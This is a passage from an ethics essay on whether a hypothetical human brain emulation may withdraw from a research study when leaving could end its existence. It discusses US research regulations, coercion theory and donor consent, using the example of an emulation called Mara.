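# The right to withdraw from research when withdrawal could end a brain emulation's existence

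## Human brain emulations and the ordinary right to leave a study

A brain emulation is a working software model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's mental life. No human emulation exists. If researchers made one, it would very likely start out as a research participant, running on a laboratory's computers at a funder's expense. Research participants may leave a study whenever they like, and for a biological person this usually means little more than no longer coming to appointments. An emulation that left might lose the computers it runs on, and without computers it would no longer exist as a running mind.

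Hardly anyone has written about how the right to withdraw should work when withdrawal could end a brain emulation's existence. Even for ordinary participants, *The Right to Withdraw from Research* (Schaefer and Wertheimer, 2010) found very little literature on withdrawal, though the literature on informed consent was extensive. Answers for emulations have to come mostly from extending rules, cases and arguments meant for biological people.

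### Making and running an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), describes the steps in emulating a brain. Researchers first record neurons firing in a live animal, using electrodes or fluorescent indicators viewed under a microscope. After the animal dies, they map its brain's structure. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers then build a model that represents the neurons and their connections with equations, and adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches the recordings. They can test the model against activity they had held back, or attach it to a simulated or robotic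 body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain by slicing it, so the donor (the biological human whose brain the researchers scanned) is already dead when the emulation first runs.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, while a "simulation" only has to produce the same outputs. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

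Once it runs, an emulation has the ordinary properties of software. Its operators can record its complete state at one moment, called a saved state, and later restart it or start several copies from that record. *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an early roadmap for the field, raised the economic impact of copyable brains and the prospect of personal backups. Operators can pause an emulation by stopping it and keeping a saved state from which it could resume, or end it by stopping it with no intention or no means of restarting it. They can also adjust its speed within the limits of the hardware. Early human emulations might well run slower than biological brains, since real-time simulation at mammalian scale strains memory and the links between processors even when modellers simplify the neurons.

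All of this depends on hosting, meaning the computers, software, power, maintenance and security that keep an emulation running or stored. Hosting a human would be expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, at a time when a single leading graphics processor held 288 gigabytes. A human brain has nearly a thousand times as many neurons, so crude scaling gives roughly one or two petabytes. The emulation would also need some sort of body and surroundings to perceive, which, if simulated, would use capacity on the same machines.

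### How far the science has come

The survey's figures, from autumn 2025, show that mapping was far less complete for larger brains. Researchers had about ten complete wiring diagrams of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*. They had finished maps of an adult female fruit fly's brain and an adult male's whole central nervous system, and models using the fly's wiring had correctly predicted neural responses in feeding and grooming. Several teams had imaged the entire brain of a larval zebrafish but were still correcting the reconstruction. The largest dense reconstruction in the mouse was one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

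Researchers are further along in mapping the brain's wiring than in recording its activity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no team had yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution; the nearest was about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish. In one of the newest fly studies in their survey, Gauthey and colleagues (2025) recorded a whole brain 28 times a second, but with a depth resolution of about ten micrometres, which is coarser than the two to six micrometres of a typical fly neuron's cell body. Simulations approaching human scale have been run on large computer clusters, but they use heavily simplified neurons and serve to test the hardware. Their wiring was not taken from any person's brain.

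The worm is the best reason for caution. Models now reproduce some of its behaviours, but Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, notes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity, although its wiring diagram is well established. A finished map of a larger brain would therefore not be an emulation of it. Mapping is also slow. The fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, and researchers expect the mouse's to take another ten to fifteen. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". That estimate comes from people close to the work, in a field that still has no agreed list of the biological details a faithful copy must include, so it is very uncertain.

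Suppose that a human emulation exists and is a person with full moral status, as competent to make decisions as any adult patient. Its moral status is in dispute. Ila Fiete, an MIT neuroscientist, told the McGovern Institute that consciousness transfer could be possible, while her colleague Caitlin Lienkaemper doubted that anyone could trust a measurement of consciousness in a machine. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* treats the status of emulations as an open question. Competence is also uncertain, because a model might talk just as its donor did without being a faithful copy, and researchers have no consensus on how accurate a copy must be.

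### What the codes and regulations require

American judges set out *The Nuremberg Code*, the oldest of the modern texts, in their 1947 judgment on Nazi doctors. Clause 9 lets the subject end the experiment once he has reached a physical or mental state in which continuing "seems to him to be impossible". This right is narrower than the one participants have now because it depends on the subject's condition, although the subject is the judge of that condition. Clause 10 requires the scientist in charge to be ready to stop if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject. Both clauses deal with situations where continuing is dangerous and stopping is safe.

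Later drafters dropped the condition. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, most recently revised in October 2024) requires researchers to tell each prospective participant of the right to refuse to participate, or to withdraw consent at any time, without reprisal.

Federally funded researchers in the United States must follow the Common Rule, whose section on consent is 45 CFR 46.116. Under paragraph (b)(8) of the official text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), researchers must tell participants that they may stop whenever they like, with no penalty and no "loss of benefits to which the subject is otherwise entitled". Under paragraph (c)(4), researchers must also explain, "when appropriate", the consequences of withdrawing and the "procedures for orderly termination of participation by the subject". The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* page, part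 of the government's continuously updated online version, showed the same part of the code in force in June 2026.

The Common Rule lets participants withdraw without penalty or loss of benefits to which they are "otherwise entitled". Schaefer and Wertheimer point out that the right to withdraw mainly protects people from penalties, since the common law already forbids researchers from physically holding them in a trial. They count losing a benefit one was otherwise entitled to as a penalty. But someone who is free to quit a job without penalty cannot expect wages after quitting, and a participant who leaves a trial likewise has no automatic claim to the payments or extra medical care that came with taking part. If hosting is a perk of enrolment, a laboratory could stop hosting a departing emulation without imposing a penalty under the letter of the rule, but if the emulation was entitled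 to hosting anyway, ending it would be about the heaviest penalty possible. The Common Rule does not settle which of these is right, because a participant's entitlements have to come from somewhere outside it.

It is doubtful that the Common Rule would cover an emulation. The 2010 guidance on withdrawal from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) quotes the regulations' definition of a human subject as "a living individual" about whom an investigator obtains data. A court might well decide that "living" does not include software. None of these texts mentions emulations, so we can only extrapolate what they would require for one.

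### What happens when a participant leaves

When a participant withdraws from an ordinary study, the research procedures and data collection stop, the researchers deal with the data and samples they already hold, and the participant goes home.

Research procedures are what researchers do to a participant, or record from one, to answer the study's question. When a participant leaves a study entirely, HHS requires investigators to stop every intervention and interaction that they carry out to get data. Its examples include giving experimental drugs, taking biopsies, timing responses to pictures on a screen, and "orchestrating environmental events or social interactions". The last example is hard to apply to an emulation, because somebody has to arrange all of its surroundings. The laboratory could stop arranging them for the experiment's sake, but stopping altogether would leave the emulation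 with no surroundings.

Data collection raises the same difficulty more sharply. Investigators must stop gathering private information about the person from any source, including by recording private behaviour without contact. A researcher who has been filming a family at home can remove the camera, but the host of an emulation cannot do the equivalent, because every backup copies the emulation's whole mind. However, the guidance forbids obtaining further information "for the research study". On that wording, a technician could go on making backups for safety while nobody on the research team read them. An emulation would have good reason to want that separation in writing, and to want someone outside the research team to control access to the backups.

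People can also withdraw from only part of a study. HHS gives the example of a lung-cancer patient who stops experimental chemotherapy after the second of six monthly cycles because of side effects. The investigator may ask whether she would still come for the follow-up scans, interviews and examinations, which continue every six months for five years if she agrees. An emulation could similarly refuse the tests but keep answering questions about how it was doing. This would be fair only if its hosting did not depend on whether it agreed to continue.

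When a participant withdraws, American rules let researchers keep the data they have already collected and go on analysing them within the approved plan, even when the data identify the person. Researchers may destroy the data if the participant asks, but they don't have to, and in trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, data gathered before withdrawal must stay in the database. The Common Rule also lets researchers warn participants that they might remove the identifiers from a sample and use it in other studies without asking again. These rules suit test scores and blood samples better than an emulation's saved state, which would still contain the person's memories and character after the name was removed, and could be restarted as that person.

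The rules contain almost nothing about going home. Their drafters had no need to provide for it, because the participants they had in mind had bodies that worked outside the laboratory and usually had somewhere to sleep. The closest provision is the phrase about orderly termination. The University of Nevada, Reno's *346. Consent and Early Withdrawal or Cessation of Participation* renders it as "orderly and safe termination", which makes sense for a patient who would fall ill on stopping a drug abruptly. But the federal paragraph is about what researchers must tell participants, and a consent form stating that the laboratory would switch off anyone who withdrew would clearly describe both the consequences of withdrawal and the procedure.

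An emulation that leaves a study may have no home to return to. The donor's body is gone, and the donor's house, if it is still standing, has no machine that could run a mind. The emulation can move to another host only if somebody transfers it and somebody else agrees to take it in.

Schaefer and Wertheimer describe the right to withdraw as universally accepted "except, perhaps," where leaving would threaten the participant's own health or the health of others. Such cases are uncommon among biological participants, but every withdrawal would be one for an emulation whose hosting is tied to its enrolment. A laboratory that relied on the exception could keep the emulation in the study indefinitely on the grounds that leaving would endanger it, even though the laboratory's own decision about the computers created the danger.

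### Mara

Mara is a hypothetical emulation whose donor has died. She is two years into a five-year study of memory. The researchers teach her new material, test what she remembers weeks and months later, and record the activity of her modelled neurons as she learns and recalls it. The study's grant pays for her hosting. One day she refuses any further tests. She understands what she is refusing, and she does not have to give a reason. The University of Nevada, Reno policy, for example, allows participants to explain why they are leaving but does not require it.

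When Mara, a brain emulation, withdraws from the study, the researchers can cancel her tests and stop recording that afternoon. Under the American rules, they can keep her two years of results. But she is still running on their machines, and somebody has to decide whether to keep her running, pause her or end her existence. The grant has three more years to run, but it funds the study she has left.

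## Why participants may leave, and what an emulation would lose by leaving

Mara's researchers might reasonably ask why she is allowed to stop at all. She is three years short of finishing, the study is expensive, and half a record of how one mind forgets may be of little use. People often commit to finishing things and face penalties if they don't. Schaefer and Wertheimer took this objection seriously. They treated the right to withdraw as an institutional right, one created by an institution's rules, like a tennis player's right to challenge a set number of line calls. The rule then needs good moral reasons to support it. Schaefer and Wertheimer wrote about biological participants, so applying their argument to Mara extends it to a case they did not consider.

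### Two explanations that fail

Robert Levine, who wrote a book on the ethics and regulation of clinical research, suggested that taking part in research is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty. If so, people who had no duty to join would have no duty to stay. Schaefer and Wertheimer replied that people can acquire an obligation by starting. Someone may have no duty to help a friend move a bureau, but once he agrees to help, he can't let go of it halfway down the stairs. They also doubted Levine's premise, because they thought people might have some duty to take part in research.

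The bureau example weakens the case for letting Mara leave less than it does for an ordinary volunteer. The helper knew what he had agreed to when he picked up his end. Mara was already in the study when she first ran, so she is more like someone who wakes up on the staircase with the bureau in her arms. Her donor may have agreed to the study, but she did not choose to start it, so she took on no obligation by starting. Her two years of cooperation may have given the researchers some reason to count on her, but not much if she never had a real chance to refuse.

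The other explanation is that research, like sex, requires consent throughout. Schaefer and Wertheimer test this with the example of a furniture maker who agrees to deliver 500 beds to a new hotel before June 1 or pay a penalty. By May he may be working only because of the penalty. If consent must always be continuous, his contract is improper, and so is nearly every other contract. If his contract is acceptable, then some agreements don't need continuous consent, and we need a further reason to think that research does, as sex does and furniture making doesn't.

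This seems logically right, but Mara's study is very different from carpentry. The researchers put new material into her memory and record what happens inside her while she recalls it. Anyone who thinks this is intimate enough to require continuous consent is basing the requirement on intimacy, which Schaefer and Wertheimer allow for elsewhere in their account.

### The five reasons applied to Mara

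Their own defence of the right rests on five reasons. Four concern the interests of participants: information asymmetry, uncertainty, the inability to hedge, and bodily integrity. The fifth is society's interest in trusting research. They said they would have preferred a single justification but did not think one existed. The strength of the right in a particular study depends on how far these five reasons apply to it.

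Investigators know far more about a trial than participants do, and no consent form can fully correct that. An unscrupulous investigator could exploit this gap to mislead participants about the risks, so the freedom to withdraw acts as a failsafe. For Mara, the gap extends to knowledge of herself, because the researchers have two years of recordings from inside her mind. They could also start a second running copy from last night's saved state, test requests to stay on it, and then approach Mara with the wording that worked. Schaefer and Wertheimer worried that even ordinary researchers, with their greater knowledge and status, might slide from persuading a participant into bullying her. Rehearsing on a copy would make that much easier. Mara also depends on the laboratory for nearly everything she knows about her position, including what her hosting costs and whether anyone else would host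 her.

Uncertainty would remain a problem even if the researchers told Mara everything. The burdens of a study are subjective, and a careful volunteer can still find them much worse than she expected. Nobody has ever been an emulation, so nobody could have told Mara or her donor what five years of memory tests would be like for one. Schaefer and Wertheimer compared the right to withdraw to the American rule that gives people three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman. That rule protects buyers because they get their money back and are no worse off than before the sale. If leaving the study means the end of Mara, a right to leave gives her very little protection against having misjudged it.

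Researchers can hedge against dropouts by recruiting more people than they need, but participants can't spread their risk by joining dozens of trials. Schaefer and Wertheimer thought that a private insurance market could not work for burdens so subjective. The difference is greater with emulations. A laboratory that lost Mara could restart an earlier saved state and continue with a participant who did not yet want to leave, though whether it should be allowed to is a separate question. One institution controls Mara's existence, her surroundings and her only backups. Her obvious hedge would be a saved state held by someone else, but she cannot make one without the laboratory's help.

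Bodily integrity is the hardest of the five to apply. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that society draws a protective line around the body. Governments may tax people's property, or seize it and compensate them, but most people think they may not take people's organs, even with compensation. Research often crosses this line with the participant's permission. Schaefer and Wertheimer argued that nobody should then have to choose between enduring more of the intrusion and accepting a penalty for stopping it.

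Mara has no flesh, so on a literal reading, bodily integrity as Schaefer and Wertheimer define it covers nothing of hers. The Irish Council for Bioethics had claimed in 2009 that a person's biometric data are an intrinsic part of that person and deserve the same protection as the body. Schaefer and Wertheimer called this implausible. They wrote that bodily integrity covers flesh and bone, but not information about them. It does not even cover flesh that has been separated from the body, since nobody regards their cut hair as part of themselves.

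Their reasoning works because an ordinary person exists apart from the information. Copying a man's fingerprints does not change him. If someone changes the numbers in Mara's model, however, she may remember or want different things. That is much closer to operating on her brain than to handling her file, and doing it without her consent should be wrong for the same reasons. It also threatens the right to withdraw, because a laboratory that can alter her whole mind might be able to remove her wish to leave. The right would then be worthless to her, so a rule against editing her decisions has to come before any rule about what happens after she makes one.

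Reading her mind is a less clear case. Recording her mind doesn't alter it, and Schaefer and Wertheimer would presumably class it with privacy, which they thought might support a separate right to control one's data but not the right to withdraw itself. For Mara, the two rights are hard to separate. An ordinary participant can keep her thoughts about leaving to herself until she decides. If the researchers can watch Mara deciding, they can act before she speaks, perhaps by saving an extra copy or moving the most valuable test forward to that afternoon.

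The computers raise a further difficulty. They are the laboratory's property, the sort of external resource that Dworkin's line leaves unprotected, but Mara's thinking happens in them as a biological person's happens in her brain. A man who gives his sister a kidney can't later take it back. The laboratory would answer that it only lent Mara the computers, and it would have a point. Bodily integrity explains well enough why nobody may tamper with her, but not obviously why anybody must keep lending her a machine.

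A reader who thinks bodily integrity makes no sense for software can drop it as a reason for the right to withdraw. Schaefer and Wertheimer noted that some philosophers deny the body any special protection, and they thought the other reasons could be enough to support the right.

American regulators built their present system after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and a visible right to leave supports public trust by helping to reassure people outside the study that researchers will not mistreat participants. Prospective emulation donors particularly need that reassurance, because they will not be alive to check how anyone treats the emulation. But Schaefer and Wertheimer also considered the harm to the public when withdrawals slow research, and judged that the public would most likely accept that harm in ordinary research. When a person drops out of a blood-pressure trial, the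 investigators lose some readings, but if Mara withdrew, hers would lose the readings and perhaps years of computing as well. If every withdrawal caused such losses, laboratories would probably make fewer emulations and look for donors who seemed unlikely to change their minds.

Schaefer and Wertheimer also described a study in which their reasons hardly apply. Participants receive an experimental treatment that they want and cannot get elsewhere, and afterwards only have to fill in a questionnaire at one, six and twelve months. They undergo no further procedures, and they know what a questionnaire involves. The investigators will not run the study unless participants put down a deposit, which they lose if they fail to answer. Schaefer and Wertheimer thought it sensible to allow this, though they left open whether the rules should make exceptions for such cases. Eric Chwang, whose 2008 article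 they cite, went further and defended agreements to give up the right or to pay for using it. In Mara's remaining three years, by contrast, the researchers would still be working on her mind, with knowledge she lacks, and she would have no way to insure herself, so she has as strong a claim as anyone to be able to leave without penalty.

### Whether being run is a benefit she is entitled to

All five are reasons not to penalise people who leave, but they do not settle what counts as a penalty. Ending Mara's hosting is a penalty only if she was entitled to it, and the Common Rule does not specify whether she was. Schaefer and Wertheimer counted both taking what someone already has and withholding what she is owed as penalties, so arguing over whether switching Mara off takes her life or merely stops supplying her with power helps neither side.

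The laboratory can find useful precedents in Schaefer and Wertheimer's article. They wrote that a participant who leaves a drug trial, and so stops getting the experimental drug, loses nothing that the researchers owed her. They also defended payments that go only to people who finish. A painter who walks out before completing a portrait has no claim to a fee, since half a portrait may be worth nothing to the person who ordered it. The laboratory could describe hosting as a payment of this kind, advanced day by day on the understanding that Mara will finish. Their test for undue inducement would not help her either. They thought an inducement undue only if it distorts a person's judgement of the risks and benefits, and the judgement that three more years of tests are better than not existing is not distorted.

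The comparison with an experimental drug is the weaker of these precedents. Mara's study is about memory, and she has to be running before it can begin. Running her would be the experimental treatment if the study were about whether emulations run stably. Here it resembles the ordinary care that a patient gets alongside a trial. Schaefer and Wertheimer noted that professional codes forbid doctors to make such care conditional on anything except payment, but the laboratory's staff are not Mara's doctors, and no code yet requires them to act as if they were.

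The payment comparison is harder to dismiss. A completion payment seems harmless because a person who fails to earn it ends up roughly where she would have been if she had never enrolled. The laboratory can say the same of Mara only if it measures her position from before the study, when she did not exist. Switching her off would then count as taking away nothing she had.

This baseline has odd consequences. Parents could stop feeding a ten-year-old and point out that she was no worse off than before they conceived her. Everything a person has, including life, counts as a gain over not having existed, so a creator could take it all back at any time without doing harm. The baseline also requires a comparison that may not make sense. When a worker quits, we can compare her position with the one she had before she took the job, because she existed at both times. Mara did not exist before the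 study, so she was neither badly off nor well off. Her donor did exist, but as a person with a living body, and the laboratory cannot return Mara to that situation. To ask how she would fare outside the study, we have to imagine some machine running her there.

Mara's side needs the baseline to be what other people morally owe her. If they owe her continued existence, ending it because she refused a test is the gravest penalty there is. This baseline is much easier to defend. It gives the right answer about the ten-year-old, and it fits the word "entitled" in the rule, since an entitlement depends on what others owe someone, not on what she had at some earlier date. But it doesn't specify what others owe her. The laboratory can accept this baseline and say that it owes Mara what it owes any stranger, which is to leave her alone, and that nobody has a moral right to unlimited use of another's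 computers.

That position is reasonable about the long run, and a laboratory's duty to fund hosting may well have limits, but it is much less convincing about the first weeks. The laboratory created her for its own purposes, knowing she would need its machines every second. It is hard to believe she has no claim even to the electricity that would keep her running while people decide what to do. If she has that claim, switching her off on the afternoon she refuses the tests is a penalty on any reasonable reading.

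### Whether staying would be voluntary

The same disagreement arises if Mara stays. Suppose the laboratory tells her that it will switch her off if she leaves the study, and she continues with the tests. Her consent would be worth little if the laboratory had coerced it.

Philosophers writing on coercion mostly start from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, one party coerces another when it aims to stop her from doing something, credibly tells her that it will make doing it worse for her, and she refrains at least partly to avoid that consequence. Mara's case easily fits this definition. But if she defied the laboratory and left, the laboratory would only have attempted to coerce her, even though it had done exactly the same thing. Some philosophers therefore reject the requirement that coercion must succeed.

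But ordinary offers have a similar structure. A travel agent who provides a holiday only to people who pay has also made it worse not to pay. The usual way to separate threats from offers is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. A robber's victim who keeps her money gets hurt, which is worse than her normal situation, so the robber has threatened her. A customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, which is her normal situation, so the travel agent has made her an offer. For Mara, the outcome to compare is leaving and being switched off by the laboratory. Whether this counts as a threat depends, again, on the baseline.

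Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events, which he saw could mean either what people predict or what morality requires. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

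Mara would prefer a baseline on which the laboratory hosts her whatever she decides, but her preference alone can't establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that electricity customers would like free electricity, but a company that cuts off people who don't pay is not coercing them. Mara's preference can make guaranteed hosting the baseline only if such hosting is either what she could have predicted or what morality requires.

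Prediction seems to be the wrong basis for deciding whether the laboratory is making Mara a threat or an offer. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses another of Nozick's examples, in which a drug dealer who regularly sells an addict a dose for $20 one day demands an unpleasant task as well. The dealer has no duty to supply drugs, but Nozick counted the new demand as a threat because the dealer had been supplying them. Mara has run every day for two years. If nobody told her that running depended on taking the tests, the laboratory is adding a condition, as the dealer did. If it explained the condition at the beginning, it can say that it has changed nothing and that she has always taken tests in exchange for hosting. It would be strange for the difference between a threat and an offer to rest entirely on that early conversation when her existence is at stake.

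Alan Wertheimer's test for coercion, in his 1987 book *Coercion*, uses a moral baseline. A proposal is coercive only if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice except to give in. Mara plainly has no reasonable choice, but whether refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be depends on whether the laboratory owes her hosting. A version of the test that Wertheimer wrote with Franklin Miller for questions of consent, quoted in Millum and Garnett's *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019), covers proposals not to fulfil an obligation as well as proposals to violate a right. If the laboratory does owe her hosting, it therefore could not avoid the charge of coercion by calling the shutdown a mere failure to provide.

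On this account her desperation is not enough to show coercion. Millum and Garnett give the example of a patient with acute appendicitis whose surgeon truthfully tells him that he is likely to die unless he agrees to an operation. He is in as much danger as a robber's victim, but the surgeon does not coerce him, because she does not propose to violate his rights. Charging a fee would not be coercion either, unless he had a right to free surgery. Hawkins and Emanuel (2005), in *Clarifying confusions about coercion*, thought that people who complain of coercion in research have more often than not misidentified what worries them, and advised keeping the word for cases where it clearly applies. Many people in the field use it more loosely. In a 2012 survey of ethics committee members, researchers and others, cited by Millum and Garnett, 82% said that an offer of payment would be coercion if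 participants felt it left them no reasonable alternative to taking part.

When the laboratory tells Mara "stay or we switch you off", the danger comes from the laboratory itself. The laboratory would like to compare itself to a surgeon treating appendicitis, but the surgeon did not cause the illness, and the patient will die of it if the surgeon goes home. If Mara's researchers all go home, she will still be running in the morning unless somebody stops her. This difference is not a complete answer, because the laboratory must keep paying for power and repairs, and over months doing nothing would end her too.

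Zimmerman based an account of coercion on this kind of control and tried to avoid appealing to moral rights. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach, and the next day offers him a terrible job that will save him from starving. A second factory owner on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Both exploit him, but Zimmerman thought only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper actively keeps him from a better situation he could otherwise have had.

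Whether Mara's laboratory resembles the kidnapper depends on what it has done about her alternatives. The resemblance is close if another institution is willing to host her and the laboratory refuses to release her saved state, or if the engineers designed her to run only on their own machines so that she could never leave. On Zimmerman's account, a man who quietly takes the lifejacket out of a non-swimmer's boat and later sells him a rescue coerces him, even though he never pushed him in. If nobody else could host Mara, and the laboratory had no hand in that, the account gives less support to the claim that she is coerced. Zimmerman held that a trader who corners the market in penicillin coerces the sick people who must buy from him, while a trader whose stock is the only one left after an accident merely exploits them. The laboratory also did not take Mara from a better life on some mainland,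 because she had no earlier life as an emulation.

In that situation, some of the pressure comes from a society that gives emulations nowhere else to go. Fisher (2013) argued in *Structural Coercion and the Power of Social and Economic Context* that social, economic and political conditions can compel people to enrol in clinical research, and that we miss this if we look only at individual studies. Her view describes Mara's position well, but it doesn't identify anyone who must now act differently.

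Other accounts drop the baseline and reach a firmer verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Feinberg looked at whether the coercer had intervened to control the victim's options, so that she could not both refuse and avoid the harm. Joan McGregor looked at bargaining power. Her conditions are that the weaker party depends on the stronger, and that the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers some great evil, such as loss of life, and takes advantage of this. Mara's case meets all of McGregor's conditions and probably Feinberg's. But such accounts can classify too much as coercion. Feinberg's would treat an extremely tempting offer as coercive if it created as much pressure as a threat.

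We may need more than one verdict on whether Mara is coerced. Millum and Garnett distinguish coercion that invalidates consent, which they analyse as Wertheimer and Miller did, from what they call coercion as subjection. A person suffers subjection when she acts to avoid something she finds unacceptable, and someone whose purposes she does not share has got her to act by helping to make this her only way out. Mara would be taking tests to stay alive, for a laboratory that was keeping her alive to get the results. On their view this is bad for her, and an ethics committee should count it among the harms of the study, but it does not by itself make her consent invalid. Her consent would be invalid only if the laboratory had a specific duty to host her, and a general duty on governments or on humanity would not be enough.

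On these theories, then, whether the laboratory coerces Mara depends mostly on what it owes her. Zimmerman complained that under moralised accounts, once people have decided who wronged whom, it hardly matters whether they also call it coercion. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, lists redundancy and circularity among the usual objections to such accounts. The label still has a practical use in Mara's case, because it affects whether the research may proceed. If the laboratory owes her hosting for even a few months and tells her that she will lose it by refusing, her agreement during those months is invalid, and the researchers should not test her.

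The problem would also affect emulations who never ask to leave. Kiener reports an argument that prisoners may feel unable to refuse anything their guards ask, because the guards control their whole environment. American research regulations list prisoners among the groups likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence and call for additional safeguards, but Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman observe in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research* (2009) that the regulations define neither term. An emulation's host controls more of her environment than any guard controls of a prisoner's. If a laboratory were known to switch off those who withdrew, another emulation might take every test cheerfully for five years and nobody could tell whether she was willing. The researchers could find out only by guaranteeing her hosting before they asked. She would also need some reason to believe the guarantee,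 perhaps the backing of someone outside the laboratory who also controlled the machines.

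## Donor, emulation and copies: who holds the right and whether it can be signed away

Mara's donor, who signed the consent form before the scan, also had a right to withdraw from the study. With present scanning methods, the donor dies before the emulation first runs, so the two can never disagree. If researchers learned to scan a brain without destroying it, Mara's donor could still be alive. The donor might come to regret the project and ask the laboratory to undo it while Mara was content to continue.

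### When the donor changes her mind

A donor who withdraws before the scan presents no difficulty, because nothing has been made from her yet. After the scan, she would have to rely on rules meant for data and samples, some of which provide for destruction. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally lets people have their personal data erased when they withdraw the consent that justified its use. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health records from about half a million volunteers, offers them a withdrawal option that includes destroying their samples. Neither was written for emulations, but a saved state derives from the donor's brain and holds more personal data than any medical record. A donor could plausibly ask the laboratory to erase Mara as it would her other data.

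These rules already limit donors' control. The European regulation lets researchers refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair their research, and it does not cover the data of the dead. UK Biobank warns volunteers that it may not be able to trace every sample it has sent out. The consent form for an American drug trial cannot offer to remove data gathered before a withdrawal, according to *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*, the University of Utah ethics board's instructions to its researchers. The National Institutes of Health's 2009 guidelines on embryonic stem cells let embryo donors change their minds only until researchers had derived a cell line from the embryo or no longer held information linking it to the donors.

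Most of these limits would save Mara for the wrong reason, because they exist to protect research results. In other American studies, investigators may destroy a participant's data on request. HHS gives the example of an investigator studying a community's social networks who agrees to omit everything collected from one member. A laboratory could use this discretion to erase Mara at her donor's request, although it was meant for data such as questionnaires.

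Under the stem cell guidelines, the donor's control ends once researchers have made something new from the donation. This is a useful limit, and for an emulation the natural equivalent is the first run. Until then nobody has woken up, and a living donor who withdraws should be able to stop the laboratory from starting her saved state. A law firm's undated summary, *FDA OHRP guidance on data retention and other considerations*, gives some support for this. It reports that federal officials regarded analyzing a stored specimen after a complete withdrawal as new data collection, and so did not allow it. The summary may describe a draft of the guidance, but the reasoning applies well here, because starting the donor's saved state would produce far more new information about her than analyzing her stored blood.

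After the first run Mara is a person, and her donor cannot have her ended, just as an egg donor cannot reclaim a child. But unlike an egg donor, Mara's donor can complain that Mara knows everything she knew on the day of the scan, including what the donor's friends told her in confidence. The ban on gathering private information about a withdrawn participant should cover Mara's memories of the donor's life. The laboratory should therefore stop probing those memories for the study and make no new copies from the original scan. Sisters who shared a bedroom cannot require each other to forget what they learned there, and likewise the laboratory should not delete Mara's memories or forbid her to talk about them, since they are hers as well.

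### Whether the donor's consent binds the emulation

Mara remembers deciding to sign the consent form, and the laboratory may want to treat that decision as hers. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt defended that view in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. She was writing about "mindclones", software minds that developers would build to match particular people, using their stored records instead of brain scans. She held that a mindclone and its biological original are the same person, so the original's request is sufficient consent. She compared creating a mindclone to plastic surgery, which also changes a person's future and which people may authorise for themselves.

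Many people would reject the premise. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival. Sixteen at least leaned towards thinking that emulation would genuinely revive them, and five leaned the other way. The group is small and has an unusual stake in the answer. The article also cites a survey of philosophers about teletransportation, a closely related thought experiment, in which 40.1% called the procedure death and 35.2% called it survival. One of the practitioners observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would by definition keep expressing enthusiasm. Mara's conviction that she signed the form is therefore weak evidence that she did.

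Rothblatt's view helps the laboratory less than it might expect, because Mara may withdraw whether or not she is the donor. If she is the donor, she has the donor's rights, including the right to stop at any time. If she is someone else, the donor's consent was never hers. Whether they are the same person matters only if the donor promised to finish or gave up the right to withdraw.

If the donor promised herself that she would see the study through, and Mara is the donor, then Mara can release herself from the promise. Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody can bind himself to himself, since whoever can bind can also release. A promise to the laboratory is harder to escape, because only the laboratory can release her from it. In a list of tentative claims, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggested that closely related digital minds might share rights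 and responsibilities, for instance over intellectual property or reputation, much as we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did. On that view Mara could inherit her donor's debts, or a promise to keep the laboratory's methods secret. But an ordinary volunteer who promises to finish a trial may still leave without penalty, and Mara can hardly have inherited a stronger obligation than her donor had.

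The laboratory might instead describe the donor's promise as a Ulysses contract, in which someone arranges for other people to override her later wishes. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements for future episodes of illness, and two American authors have proposed comparable ones for patients who receive animal organs. These arrangements are defensible when the person knows roughly what is coming, expects it to cloud her judgement, and wants to protect herself.

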